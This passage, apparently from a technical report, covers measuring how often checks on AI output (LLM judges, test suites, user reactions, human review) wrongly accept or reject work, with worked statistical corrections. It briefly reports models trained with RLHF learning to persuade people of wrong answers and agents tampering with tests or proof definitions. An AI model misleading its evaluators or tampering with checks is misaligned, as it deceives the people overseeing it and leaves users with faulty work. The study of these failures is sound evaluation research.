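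In *OneCodeReviewBench*, one author reviewed all 150 cases without seeing the stored answers and matched 149. The only mismatch occurred because the review material left out a relevant exclusion. In another case, the material left out the rule for which category takes priority, but the author's answer still matched. An author may already know such rules, so a match doesn't show that the material was sufficient.

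How often experts agree depends on whether their mistakes are independent, as well as on how often they are right. Experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer, and all experts made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be right about 82% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A perfect judge would then agree with any one expert only 82% of the time, and the expert's mistakes would look like the judge's. If the experts shared a weakness for polished formatting, they could agree just as often but be right less often. The benchmark's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which is close to the experts' 71% but doesn't show how often either was right.

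### When people approve wrong work

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward approximates human approval. It compared this imperfect reward with an exact one, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every unit test. People then evaluated the models' output.

With the imperfect reward, models learned to persuade people of wrong answers. With the exact reward, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The share of wrong answers that people approved also grew much less than with the imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, more answers were right, but evaluators often chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing. Presentation can therefore lead people, like LLM judges, to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

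These models are old, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how persuasive models are. An even older experiment, by Perry, Srivastava and others (2023), found a related weakness in developers who used AI assistants. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary, these developers were more likely to write insecure code and more confident that it was secure.

### Users' reactions as labels

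Expert labels are slow to produce, and *GDPval*'s graders needed more than an hour for each comparison. Users react to output without being asked, and *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turned those reactions into labels. The team collected 125,528 trajectories, which are records of conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at the team's company who used it for their daily work. Qwen-Plus, a language model, labelled each user message by the user's reaction to the previous response. It had to cite the user's words and choose "neutral" when the reaction was unclear.

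After the first round of each conversation, which only sets the task, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers rarely praised good work and usually moved on to the next request. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the task, 21.1% about misunderstandings and 6.3% about changes nobody had asked for, such as new colours on a page. A test suite could easily miss these unrequested changes.

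A complaint can also be unfair, for instance when the assistant did exactly what the user asked. Qwen-Plus therefore recorded separately whether each evaluation was reasonable, so that the team could discount or remove unfair complaints before training. It marked about 0.8% of the negative labels as unfair. These engineers may have been fair nearly every time, or the model may tend to classify unfair complaints as reasonable.

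The team treats the labels as consistent because 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But Qwen-Plus labelled both the rounds and the conversations, so it could have made the same mistake in both. Baumann and colleagues tested a different model on a similar task against human labels. In 67% of cases, the model chose the correct category out of four, and in 79% it correctly identified whether the user had objected at all.

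### Training on the reactions

As a baseline, the Qwen Team trained a model to imitate everything the assistant had written in these conversations. Discarding the responses users rejected lowered its average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving them a weight of 0.8 instead raised the score to 44.4%, so rejected responses evidently still contain a lot of useful work.

The team's preferred method, Span-KTO, also pushes the model away from rejected responses. For each response, or span, it calculates

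r = Σ log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model in training and a frozen copy of the original give to each token. It compares r with a running average z. Training minimises −σ(β(r − z)) for approved spans, which makes them more likely, and −σ(−β(r − z)) for rejected ones, which makes them less likely. Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The model simply imitates neutral spans.

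Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation, and 28.1% compared with 14.8% on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark. Both methods used the same conversations, so extra data doesn't explain the gain. But the team compared the best checkpoint (saved version) from each method, which may inflate the results. A higher score on SWE-bench's tests also doesn't show that users were more satisfied.

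Feedback from general chat may be less useful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on it improved results on MTBench, a set of conversational questions, but not on a harder benchmark. The Qwen Team's users, by contrast, were professionals who could often explain exactly what had gone wrong.

### How faithful users are

*The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers because the intent is theirs. This is reasonable for things users can see and do report. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, describe success signals from real use as "noisy, delayed, and sparse". For example, a fault in a report that a program generates once a year may not appear until long after the conversation that produced the program has ended.

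Many users say nothing when an answer is wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Many users sent only one message, so they never reacted to the answer. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in 50% of the failures.

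Those labels come from a model too. Potts and Sudhof report that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of them, with a kappa of 0.84, when both were given the same summary of each conversation. When they were given only the conversations, kappa was 0.62. The shared summary made the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Newer models failed on fewer than 10% of a sample of the old requests, but no users replied to the new answers, so nobody knows how many of the remaining failures users would have noticed.

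Dissatisfied users who do reply may not express their dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues asked models to rank 824 user messages from ChatGPT conversations by how likely each was to follow a response that the user had marked as dissatisfying. They scored the rankings by average precision across all cut-offs. Random ranking would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone, and the best method reached only about 33%.

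Developers are more vocal, objecting after roughly 46% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, but they probably still missed many hidden defects. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a static analyser found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Users objected about as often in both cases. They also kept a larger share of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly everything (65.0%) than when they shared the writing (55.9%). The projects may have differed, and some of the warnings may be false alarms, but acceptance was a poor guide to security.

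Span-KTO trains a model to imitate responses that drew a neutral reaction, so if users don't notice a security hole and don't object, the model learns to write code with similar holes.

### Intent that appears after the result

*The Verification Horizon* argues that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out, and that such counterexamples are hard to predict. One engineer in its data complained that there "should be no scrollbar when data doesn't overflow the screen", a requirement few people would write down before seeing an unnecessary scrollbar.

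Some of these complaints may reflect a change of mind, and others an expectation the user had all along but never mentioned. In *SWE-chat*, a model classified users as "mind changers" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects details while keeping the same goal. This suggests that people refine what they want much more often than they abandon it, although the classification matched human labels only 69% of the time.

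Any fixed set of reference labels can therefore go out of date. Suppose reviewers label 100 programs for removing duplicates, 60 as right and 40 as wrong. A check passes 57 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so its true-accept rate is 95% and its false-accept rate is 10%. The person who asked for the program then sees the output [4, 3, 1] and realises that the original order matters. Ten of the programs labelled right turn out to be wrong, and the check had passed all ten. It now passes 47 of 50 right programs and 14 of 50 wrong ones, so its false-accept rate has risen to 28%, although neither the check nor the programs have changed.

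Blaming an agent for missing a requirement that nobody stated or implied would be unfair. Evaluators can give each output two labels, one for whether it met the request as written and another for whether the person wants it now. If they also keep the outputs and the reasons for each label, they can find and review the labels that a new counterexample affects.

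## How a proxy's error rates are measured and corrected

Reference labels take a lot of work to produce, so people usually label a small sample of outputs and use it to estimate a check's error rates on the rest. How they draw the sample determines which errors they can find.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

1. Fix the population. Decide which system, tasks, settings and version of the check the rates should describe, for example all the patches one coding agent submitted in a month.
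2. Run the check on the whole population and record every verdict, counting crashes of the check separately.
3. Draw one random sample from the outputs that passed and another from those that failed.
4. Shuffle the two samples together and have people label them without seeing the verdicts.
5. Estimate the true-accept and false-accept rates, with intervals, and correct the pass rate.
6. Repeat the procedure when the system, the check or the tasks change.

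Labellers who see the check's verdict tend to shift their labels towards it, which makes the check look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which uses a judge to decide whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed labellers the judge's verdict.

In the earlier example, the check passed 355 of the 1,000 programs and failed 645. People label 200 programs from each group and find that 39 of the 200 passes are wrong and 5 of the 200 failures are right.

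| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong | Estimated right in whole group | Estimated wrong in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (355) | 161 | 39 | 285.8 | 69.2 |
| Failed (645) | 5 | 195 | 16.1 | 628.9 |

The estimated true-accept rate is 94.7% (285.8/301.9), and the estimated false-accept rate is 9.9% (69.2/698.1). These estimates are scaled up to the whole group because passes make up a larger share of the sample than of the group. Without scaling, the same labels would give rates of 97.0% (161/166) and 16.7% (39/234).

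The five right programs among the failures are too few to give a precise estimate. A 95% interval for their share runs from 0.8% to 5.7%, or between 5 and 37 right programs among the 645. With the other estimates held fixed, the true-accept rate could be between about 0.89 and 0.98. The same method gives a range of roughly 0.07 to 0.13 for the false-accept rate.

Labeling only the passes, which are the outputs people use, would show that about 80% of them are right, but not how many right programs the check rejected. The true-accept rate could be anywhere from 31%, if all 645 rejected programs were right, to 100%, if all were wrong.

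### No errors found, and errors that repeat

If a sample with n labels contains no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were e, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n.

So if a check rejects all 30 wrong programs in a sample, its false-accept rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1.25%, as the earlier example required for 80% precision on hard tasks, would require the check to reject about 240 wrong programs without a mistake.

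These intervals assume that the labelled outputs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) audited 2,821 programs from training runs of a small model. Each had passed the ordinary tests of MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, but failed MBPP+, which has about 105 tests per task instead of three. The audit confirmed that 47.6% of the programs were wrong. If the programs were independent, the 95% interval would be less than four percentage points wide. But a weak test accepts the same mistake every time it appears, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of programs. Zhang's interval, which accounts for this, runs from 36.4% to 60.5%.

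The audit also suggests that a stronger check may be an unreliable reference. MBPP+ rejected all of these programs, but the audit could confirm errors in only about half of them.

### Correcting a pass rate

A raw pass rate is accurate only if false accepts and false rejects are equally common. With the example's error rates, this happens when two thirds of the programs are correct. The pass rate is too high if fewer are correct and too low if more are. It can also be close to accurate despite many errors, because the two kinds partly cancel. The catalogue judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, but its overall rate was only four points off.

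Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an output can pass. With p for the pass rate, and π, T and F for the base rate, true-accept rate and false-accept rate as before,

p = πT + (1 − π)F = F + π(T − F).

Solving for π gives

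π = (p − F) / (T − F) = (p − F) / J.

This calculation gave 30% as the share of right programs among the 1,000. The 400 labels give nearly the same answer, 301.9 right programs. The formula becomes useful with the next batch, which nobody has labelled. If the check passes 14.25% of that batch and the error rates still hold, the share of right programs is (0.1425 − 0.10)/0.85, or 5%.

Dividing by J makes the correction unstable when the check is weak. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, so J is 0.10. If 30% of the outputs are right, the judge accepts 53% of all outputs. If the false-accept rate is measured as 48% instead of 50%, the corrected estimate of the share that are right is 42%. A measured rate of 52% gives 12.5%, and one of 54% gives −17%. With the stronger check, a two-point error in F changes the estimate by less than two points.

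Corrected rates can fall below zero in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, this happened to three of the four rates for a catalogue with only three labelled titles that were really missing from it.

### Borrowing error rates from another system

Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying the same correction to several models saves labels, but the judge may be much better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found that on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A Gemma judge showed the same pattern, at 0.53 and 0.18, so the gap isn't explained by a judge sharing a family with one of the models.

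When two models are corrected with one shared set of error rates, any difference between their true rates biases the comparison, magnified by 1/J. In the case study, one such comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts. The paper therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing rates. Sharing is justified only if the interval for the difference includes zero, but that doesn't prove that the rates match, because a small sample gives a wide interval.

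Error rates can also vary within one system's outputs, for instance between short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the two error rates in the estimate, and one version of its method lets them differ between groups of outputs.

### How much uncertainty remains

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

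variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + π²T(1 − T)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of outputs the check graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in a separate labelled set. The first term comes from the finite size of the batch, and the others come from uncertainty in the error rates.

For the 1,000 programs, labelling 100 wrong and 100 right outputs gives a 95% interval of about ±6.2 percentage points. Labelling 200 programs at random and ignoring the check gives ±6.4, so the check barely helps with an equal split. The paper's rule for a better split sets m₀ to roughly (1/p − 1)√((1 − specificity)/(1 − T)) times m₁, where specificity is the share of wrong outputs that the check rejects. In the example, this means labelling about 144 wrong outputs and 56 right ones, which narrows the interval to ±5.7. If the check also graded an unlimited number of further programs,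 the interval would narrow to ±4.5. Nobody knows which outputs are wrong before labelling them, so the paper suggests using a small pilot sample to set the split.

Some judges are too weak to be worth correcting. For a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, the paper's condition implies that J must exceed about 0.71 before correction can beat using the same labels on a plain random sample. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The Arena result treats users' votes as the truth, so inconsistent votes make the judges look less accurate. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

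### Turning scores into probabilities

A judge that gives scores has a different false-positive rate and false-negative rate at each threshold for accepting an output. A reliability curve shows what the scores mean in practice by plotting each score against the share of outputs with that score that people labelled correct.

| Score | Share right | Calibrated score | Precision if this score or higher passes | True-accept rate | False-accept rate |
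|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 0.30 | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 50% | 0.45 | 60% | 89% | 70% |
| 8 | 40% | 0.45 | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| 9 | 70% | 0.70 | 75% | 56% | 22% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.80 | 80% | 30% | 9% |

Outputs with a score of 8 were right less often than those with a 7, probably by chance. Monotone (isotonic) regression assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Where the data break this order, it merges neighbouring scores, so 7 and 8 both get a 0.45 chance of being right. The average stays the same, and the judge's ranking is unchanged except that 7 and 8 are now tied.

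The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An output is worth accepting if its chance of being right exceeds a/(a + r), where a is the harm from accepting a wrong output and r is the harm from rejecting a right one. If the two harms are equal, the limit is 0.5, and outputs scoring 9 or 10 should pass. If accepting a wrong output is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the limit is 0.75, and only outputs scoring 10 should pass. A threshold chosen to do well on one labelled set will look slightly too good on that set, so its error rates should be measured on freshly labelled outputs.

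### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the check's average verdict on a large set of outputs and adds the average difference between label and verdict on a small random sample:

estimate = mean verdict on all outputs + mean (label − verdict) on labelled outputs.

Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 programs and find 14 wrong ones that passed and 3 right ones that failed. On net, the check passed 11 too many, or 5.5% of the sample. Subtracting this from the pass rate of 35.5% gives an estimate that 30% of the programs are right.

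The method works with scores as well as pass/fail verdicts, and it never divides by J. A refined version, PPI++, weights the check by how well its verdicts correlate with the labels. If there is no correlation, the weight is zero and the estimate is the average of the labels.

The net error that prediction-powered inference subtracts depends on the base rate. In the batch where only 5% of programs are right, the pass rate is 14.25%. Subtracting the old net error of 5.5 points gives 8.75%, whereas Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the correct 5%. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels from each system or batch. In the simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using new labels avoided the bias caused by reusing error rates from elsewhere.

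### The limit on labels saved

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels a judge can save. They compared methods that give unbiased estimates from a random sample of labels and any number of judge verdicts. Even the best method can save at most a share ρ² of the labels, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. For pass/fail verdicts,

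ρ² = π(1 − π)J² / (p(1 − p)).

For the running example this is 0.66, so 100 labels and a very large number of verdicts could be as informative as almost 300 labels alone.

The savings are smaller when the judge is no better than the system it grades. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the reference at least half the time but no more often than the system is right. The judge can then save at most half the labels, however many outputs it grades, and it often saves less. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 92% of its right answers and 28% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with the reference on 90% of answers but saves only 30% of the labels.

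A weak judge can also reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might grade models A and B on 100 yes/no questions by comparing their answers with its own, which are wrong on 20 of the questions. Both models answer the other 80 correctly. On the 20 that the judge gets wrong, A answers 10 correctly and B answers 15. The judge marks those correct answers as wrong and the models' wrong answers as correct, because they match its own. It therefore gives A 90 points and B 85, although A answered 90 questions correctly and B answered 95.

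The experiments used models that are now old, but the proof holds for any models, provided that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If checking is much easier, the judge can be right far more often than the system, and the limit on label savings rises. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could save up to three quarters of the labels. Checking with a test suite is often much easier than doing the task, since running a program is easier than writing it.

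### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, combine score calibration with a test of whether the calibration still holds for a new system. They had five systems answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena:

- Llama 3.3 70B
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a changed prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a version instructed to be unhelpful

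A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer. The reference scores came from GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much. The study therefore measured how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, not how well it agrees with people.

The method uses reference scores for a small share of the first system's answers. It fits a monotone regression that predicts an answer's reference score from its judge score. A second version also uses the answer's length, to allow for length bias. The fitted function then converts the judge's scores for all five systems into predicted reference scores.

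Using all the prompts and reference scores for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. Across all sample sizes and label shares, it averaged 94%, compared with 91% for the raw judge scores. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful system, which should be easy to rank. If every method got those four right, the averages for the other six were about 91% with calibration and 85% without.

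The 99% result cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. The paper reports this as a 14-fold saving, which depends on using one calibration for five systems. For a single system, the saving is 8.8-fold. Neither figure includes the cost of testing whether the calibration carries over.

Calibration made a much larger difference to the intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but intervals around the raw judge scores never contained it in 50 repetitions. They accounted for chance in the choice of prompts but not for systematic error in the judge's scores, so more prompts would only have narrowed them around the wrong value. Coverage was still only 15% to 52% when the scores were calibrated but the learned function was treated as exact. Landesberg and Narayan reached about 95% by resampling the data many times, relearning the function each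 time, and adding the average remaining error on the labelled answers, as prediction-powered inference does. When only 5% of 1,000 answers had reference scores, about 90% of the variance came from the calibration.

They also tried reweighting the first system's old answers to represent another system, so that they wouldn't need to generate new ones. Even with stabilised weights, this ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, because too few of the old answers resembled what the other systems would typically write.

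### Testing whether a calibration carries over

To check whether a judge's calibration holds for a new system, Landesberg and Narayan obtain reference scores for a sample of the system's answers, ideally 50 to 200. They subtract the calibrated judge score from each reference score and test whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, the calibrated scores are too high or too low on average for that system, so Landesberg and Narayan either recalibrate or refuse to report an average score for it.

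The three ordinary systems passed, but the unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge rated it 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini rated its own programs 0.065 too high even after calibration. This is better evidence that a judge favours its own work than raw scores would be, though the programs may have contained errors that GPT-4o-mini tends to miss in anyone's code.

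Passing the test shows only that no large average error appeared. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02, and the test will often miss an error of 0.03. Two good systems may differ by less than 0.03. Errors can also cancel in the average, for example if the judge scores long answers too high and short ones too low.

Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with Rogan and Gladen's correction on 9,999 pairs of answers, using a judge whose J averaged about 0.41. Their method gave intervals one-ninth as wide, partly because it uses the judge's full score, while the correction reduces that score to pass or fail. But their method did worse than the correction when the base rate differed between the calibration and test sets, because calibrated scores depend on the base rate. With 30% positive labels in the calibration set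 and about 51% in the test set, their estimate was 0.14 too low, while Rogan and Gladen's correction stayed within about 0.01 on average.

### Planting errors

Another way to measure a check is to give it outputs whose correctness is known in advance. Mutation testing does this for test suites. A tool makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and runs the tests on this "mutant". If a test fails, the suite has caught the fault. The share of mutants caught is the mutation score, and the share missed is the suite's false-accept rate on mutants.

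The loop condition in the fast version of `largestDivisor` should be `i * i <= n`, and replacing `<=` with `<` gives the faulty version that passed the tests for 15 and 7. This surviving mutant shows where a test is missing, and a test for 9 catches it. Replacing `i * i` with `i` makes the loop run longer but never changes the answer, so no test of the result can catch it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and have to exclude it from the score, often after checking by hand.

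Mutants resemble real faults only in part. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs and found that suites that caught more mutants also caught more of the real faults, even when coverage was the same. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants from the usual kinds of change. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found only weak correlations after controlling for the number of tests, though suites with the highest mutation scores still caught more real faults than random suites of the same size. A mutation score is a good guide to where a suite needs more tests, but a suite that misses 5% of mutants may miss a much larger share of an AI system's mistakes, because changing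 one operator rarely imitates a misread request or a forgotten requirement.

Near misses serve the same purpose for outputs other than programs. *AgentSynth* used altered computer sessions, including some that narrowly failed, to test for false accepts, and some with harmless changes, to test for false rejects. Test suites also need to be checked with harmless variants, such as a correct program that is structured differently or words its messages differently.

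Wrong outputs that a system produces naturally are a better guide to its errors. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and looked for those that passed MBPP's ordinary tests but failed MBPP+. Without human labels, this identified which tasks had weak tests, although people still had to decide which programs were really wrong.

### When to measure again

| What changes | What goes out of date | What to do |
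|---|---|---|
| The model, prompt or settings of the system being checked | Error rates and calibrated scores | Label outputs from the new system |
| The judge's model, prompt or threshold, or the tests | Error rates and calibrated scores | Run the new check on outputs that already have labels |
| The mix of tasks | Precision and calibrated scores, often the error rates too | Label a sample from the new mix |
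| What people want, or the labelling guide | The reference labels | Review the affected labels and recalculate |
| The check becomes a target for selection or training | Above all, the false-accept rate | Label passes and failures from the optimised system |
| Software libraries or test machines | Error rates, especially false rejects | Run the check on programs known to be right |

Changing the check is the easiest case, because old labels remain valid for old outputs. A new system needs new labels, as *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) shows. In that study, language models wrote short Python checks and revised them after seeing examples of false accepts and false rejects. On a benchmark of function calls, GPT-5.4's revisions raised the checks' F1 score, which combines precision with the true-accept rate, from 30.1 to 85.1 on outputs from GPT-4.1. On outputs from Gemini 2.5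 Flash-Lite, the revised checks scored 49.7, the same as the first drafts.

Other checks, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro for an instruction-following benchmark, did almost as well on the second model's outputs (79.5) as on the first's (81.5). F1 also depends on the share of outputs that are right, so part of any difference between models may come from that share. The 85.1 is probably too high as well, since it appears to come from the same labelled outputs that guided the revisions, and labels used to improve a check can no longer give a fair measure of it.

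A company that offers a judge over the internet may also update the model without changing its name. Running the judge on the same labelled outputs every week would cost little and would reveal a large change. A change in the overall pass rate is another warning sign, but a steady pass rate is only weak evidence that the judge is unchanged, because a fall in the share of correct outputs can offset a rise in false accepts.

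## Which check catches which failure, and what each costs

A false-accept rate combines all the ways an output can be wrong. Two checks with the same rate may miss different failures, in which case using both can be worthwhile. The table compares five checks on code. It assumes a typed language, tests written by someone other than the builder, a proof about the program's results, and a judge and a reviewer who both have the request and the code. The marks are rough judgments from the evidence on each check, not measured rates, and "partial" covers a wide range.

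| Failure | Compiler | Tests | Proof | LLM judge | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed code | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable | Partial | Partial |
| Type errors | Reliable | Partial | Reliable | Partial | Partial |
| Wrong results on ordinary inputs | Blind | Reliable | Reliable | Partial | Partial |
| Wrong results on rare inputs | Blind | Partial | Reliable | Partial | Partial |
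| Parts that fail when combined | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Security flaws | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Poor maintainability | Blind | Blind | Blind | Partial | Partial |
| Misunderstood request | Blind | Partial | Blind | Partial | Reliable (if the reviewer set the task) |
| Tampering with the check | Blind | Blind | Partial | Partial | Partial |

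Tests catch a type error only on lines they run. A compiler can confirm that one part of a program passes a number to another, but not that both parts use the same unit. Rust's compiler prevents memory faults but doesn't catch a missing password check. A proof covers only the attacks and interactions included in the statement being proved.

Even a large test suite can miss many faults on rare inputs. Regehr describes a C compiler written by Claude that passed the "torture" tests of GCC, an established compiler, but still had 34 bugs that made it translate programs wrongly. He thinks Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random test programs, would have exposed these bugs during development.

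Failures in how parts work together can get past every check in the table. Sion and April cite SpecBench's finding that frontier agents pass the visible tests on large tasks but still fail hidden tests that combine several features. Human reviewers miss such failures too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) quote a developer whose team merged an AI-written fix for one problem and only then realised that it would break the way people normally view their mail.

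Human review is rated only "partial" for maintainability because maintainers disagree with one another or change their minds, as METR's study showed. It may still be the best check available, since Regehr knows of no good automatic test for a program's architecture.

Tests cannot detect tampering because, as *The Verification Horizon* points out, they examine only the final state of the project. A judge or reviewer can notice that an agent edited the tests, but only with a record of the agent's actions. A proof checker can report placeholders and added assumptions, but not a definition that the agent has quietly changed.

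### What a check costs

The price of running a check is often the smallest part of its cost. Someone has to build it, people wait for its verdict, and both kinds of error cost something. For each output,

cost = B/N + r + d + π(1 − T)k + (1 − π)Fh.

Here B is the cost of building the check, spread over N outputs; r is the cost of running it once; d is the cost of the delay; k is the cost of investigating a false reject; and h is the harm from a false accept. As before, π is the base rate, and T and F are the true-accept and false-accept rates.

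In the example with 1,000 programs, 1.5% are false rejects and 7% are false accepts. Suppose running the tests costs 0.1 per program, investigating a false reject costs 20, and a wrong program in use does 500 worth of harm. False rejects then cost 0.3 per program and false accepts cost 35. A test suite that takes ten times as long to run but halves the false accepts would easily be worth it.

Building a good test suite can take a lot of work. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took engineers about 33 minutes per task. Models can do some of this work more cheaply. In Sion and April's study, an independent tester used about 67,000 tokens per service when it worked from the specification alone and 126,000 when it also read the code. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, that is about $0.67 and $1.26 per service.

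Running the tests mainly takes machine time. A suite that runs for ten minutes on a machine rented at $0.30 an hour costs five cents per run, though a large project may need many machines or run its tests after every edit.

LLM judges are also cheap for short texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 verdicts, each on one rubric criterion. Three of the judges were fast, lower-priced language models, and another was Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text.

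| Judge | Cost of 5,003 verdicts | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | $0.01 | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.83 | $0.37 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.16 | $0.83 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.48 | $4.09 | 16 minutes |

In most comparisons, Jev's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the language models. At these prices, scoring a web page on 26 criteria would cost about one cent with Luna and eleven cents with Gemini. The real cost would be higher, because the essays, chat replies and similar texts in the study are much shorter than a page's source code and screenshots.

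At an assumed $100 an hour for an expert's time, one of *GDPval*'s hour-long comparisons costs as much as 24,000 verdicts from Gemini, the most expensive judge in the table.

A person also has to settle some false rejects. In Sion and April's study, two correct programs failed because a test required them to accept passwords containing characters that the computer could not encode. The specification didn't cover such passwords, but the reference program accepted them, so the usual check of running the test on a correct program did not expose the fault.

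### Review as the bottleneck

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output per developer had roughly doubled, and total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

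The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to receive a human approval without comment. Reviewers who approve without comment may have read the code carefully or not at all, so the 68% probably overstates how much of the code people checked.

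The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that this measure can miss defects and poor maintainability. People don't undo a change because of a fault they haven't found.

AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is only a correlation, since the AI-authored changes may have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure.

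The company's spending helps explain why review became the constraint. In April 2026 it spent about $856 per developer on Claude Code, and developers averaged 44 pull requests each, so the tool cost roughly $19 per pull request. Half an hour of an engineer's review time, at $100 an hour, would cost $50.

Newman and colleagues found similar pressure at a large multinational software company, where they surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Since AI-assisted coding began, 56% had found it harder to keep up with the volume and 22% easier. Only 9% of those invited took part, so developers with complaints may be overrepresented.

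Most respondents who used AI for review said it made their reviews better and faster. As a group, however, users of AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than other developers did, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI.

AI review may be more useful for changing what people look at. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 56% spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. Human reviewers have their greatest advantage over the other checks in catching misunderstood requests. But 49% said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often. A reviewer can't easily check a change against its author's intent if the author doesn't know why it is there.

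### Checks in sequence

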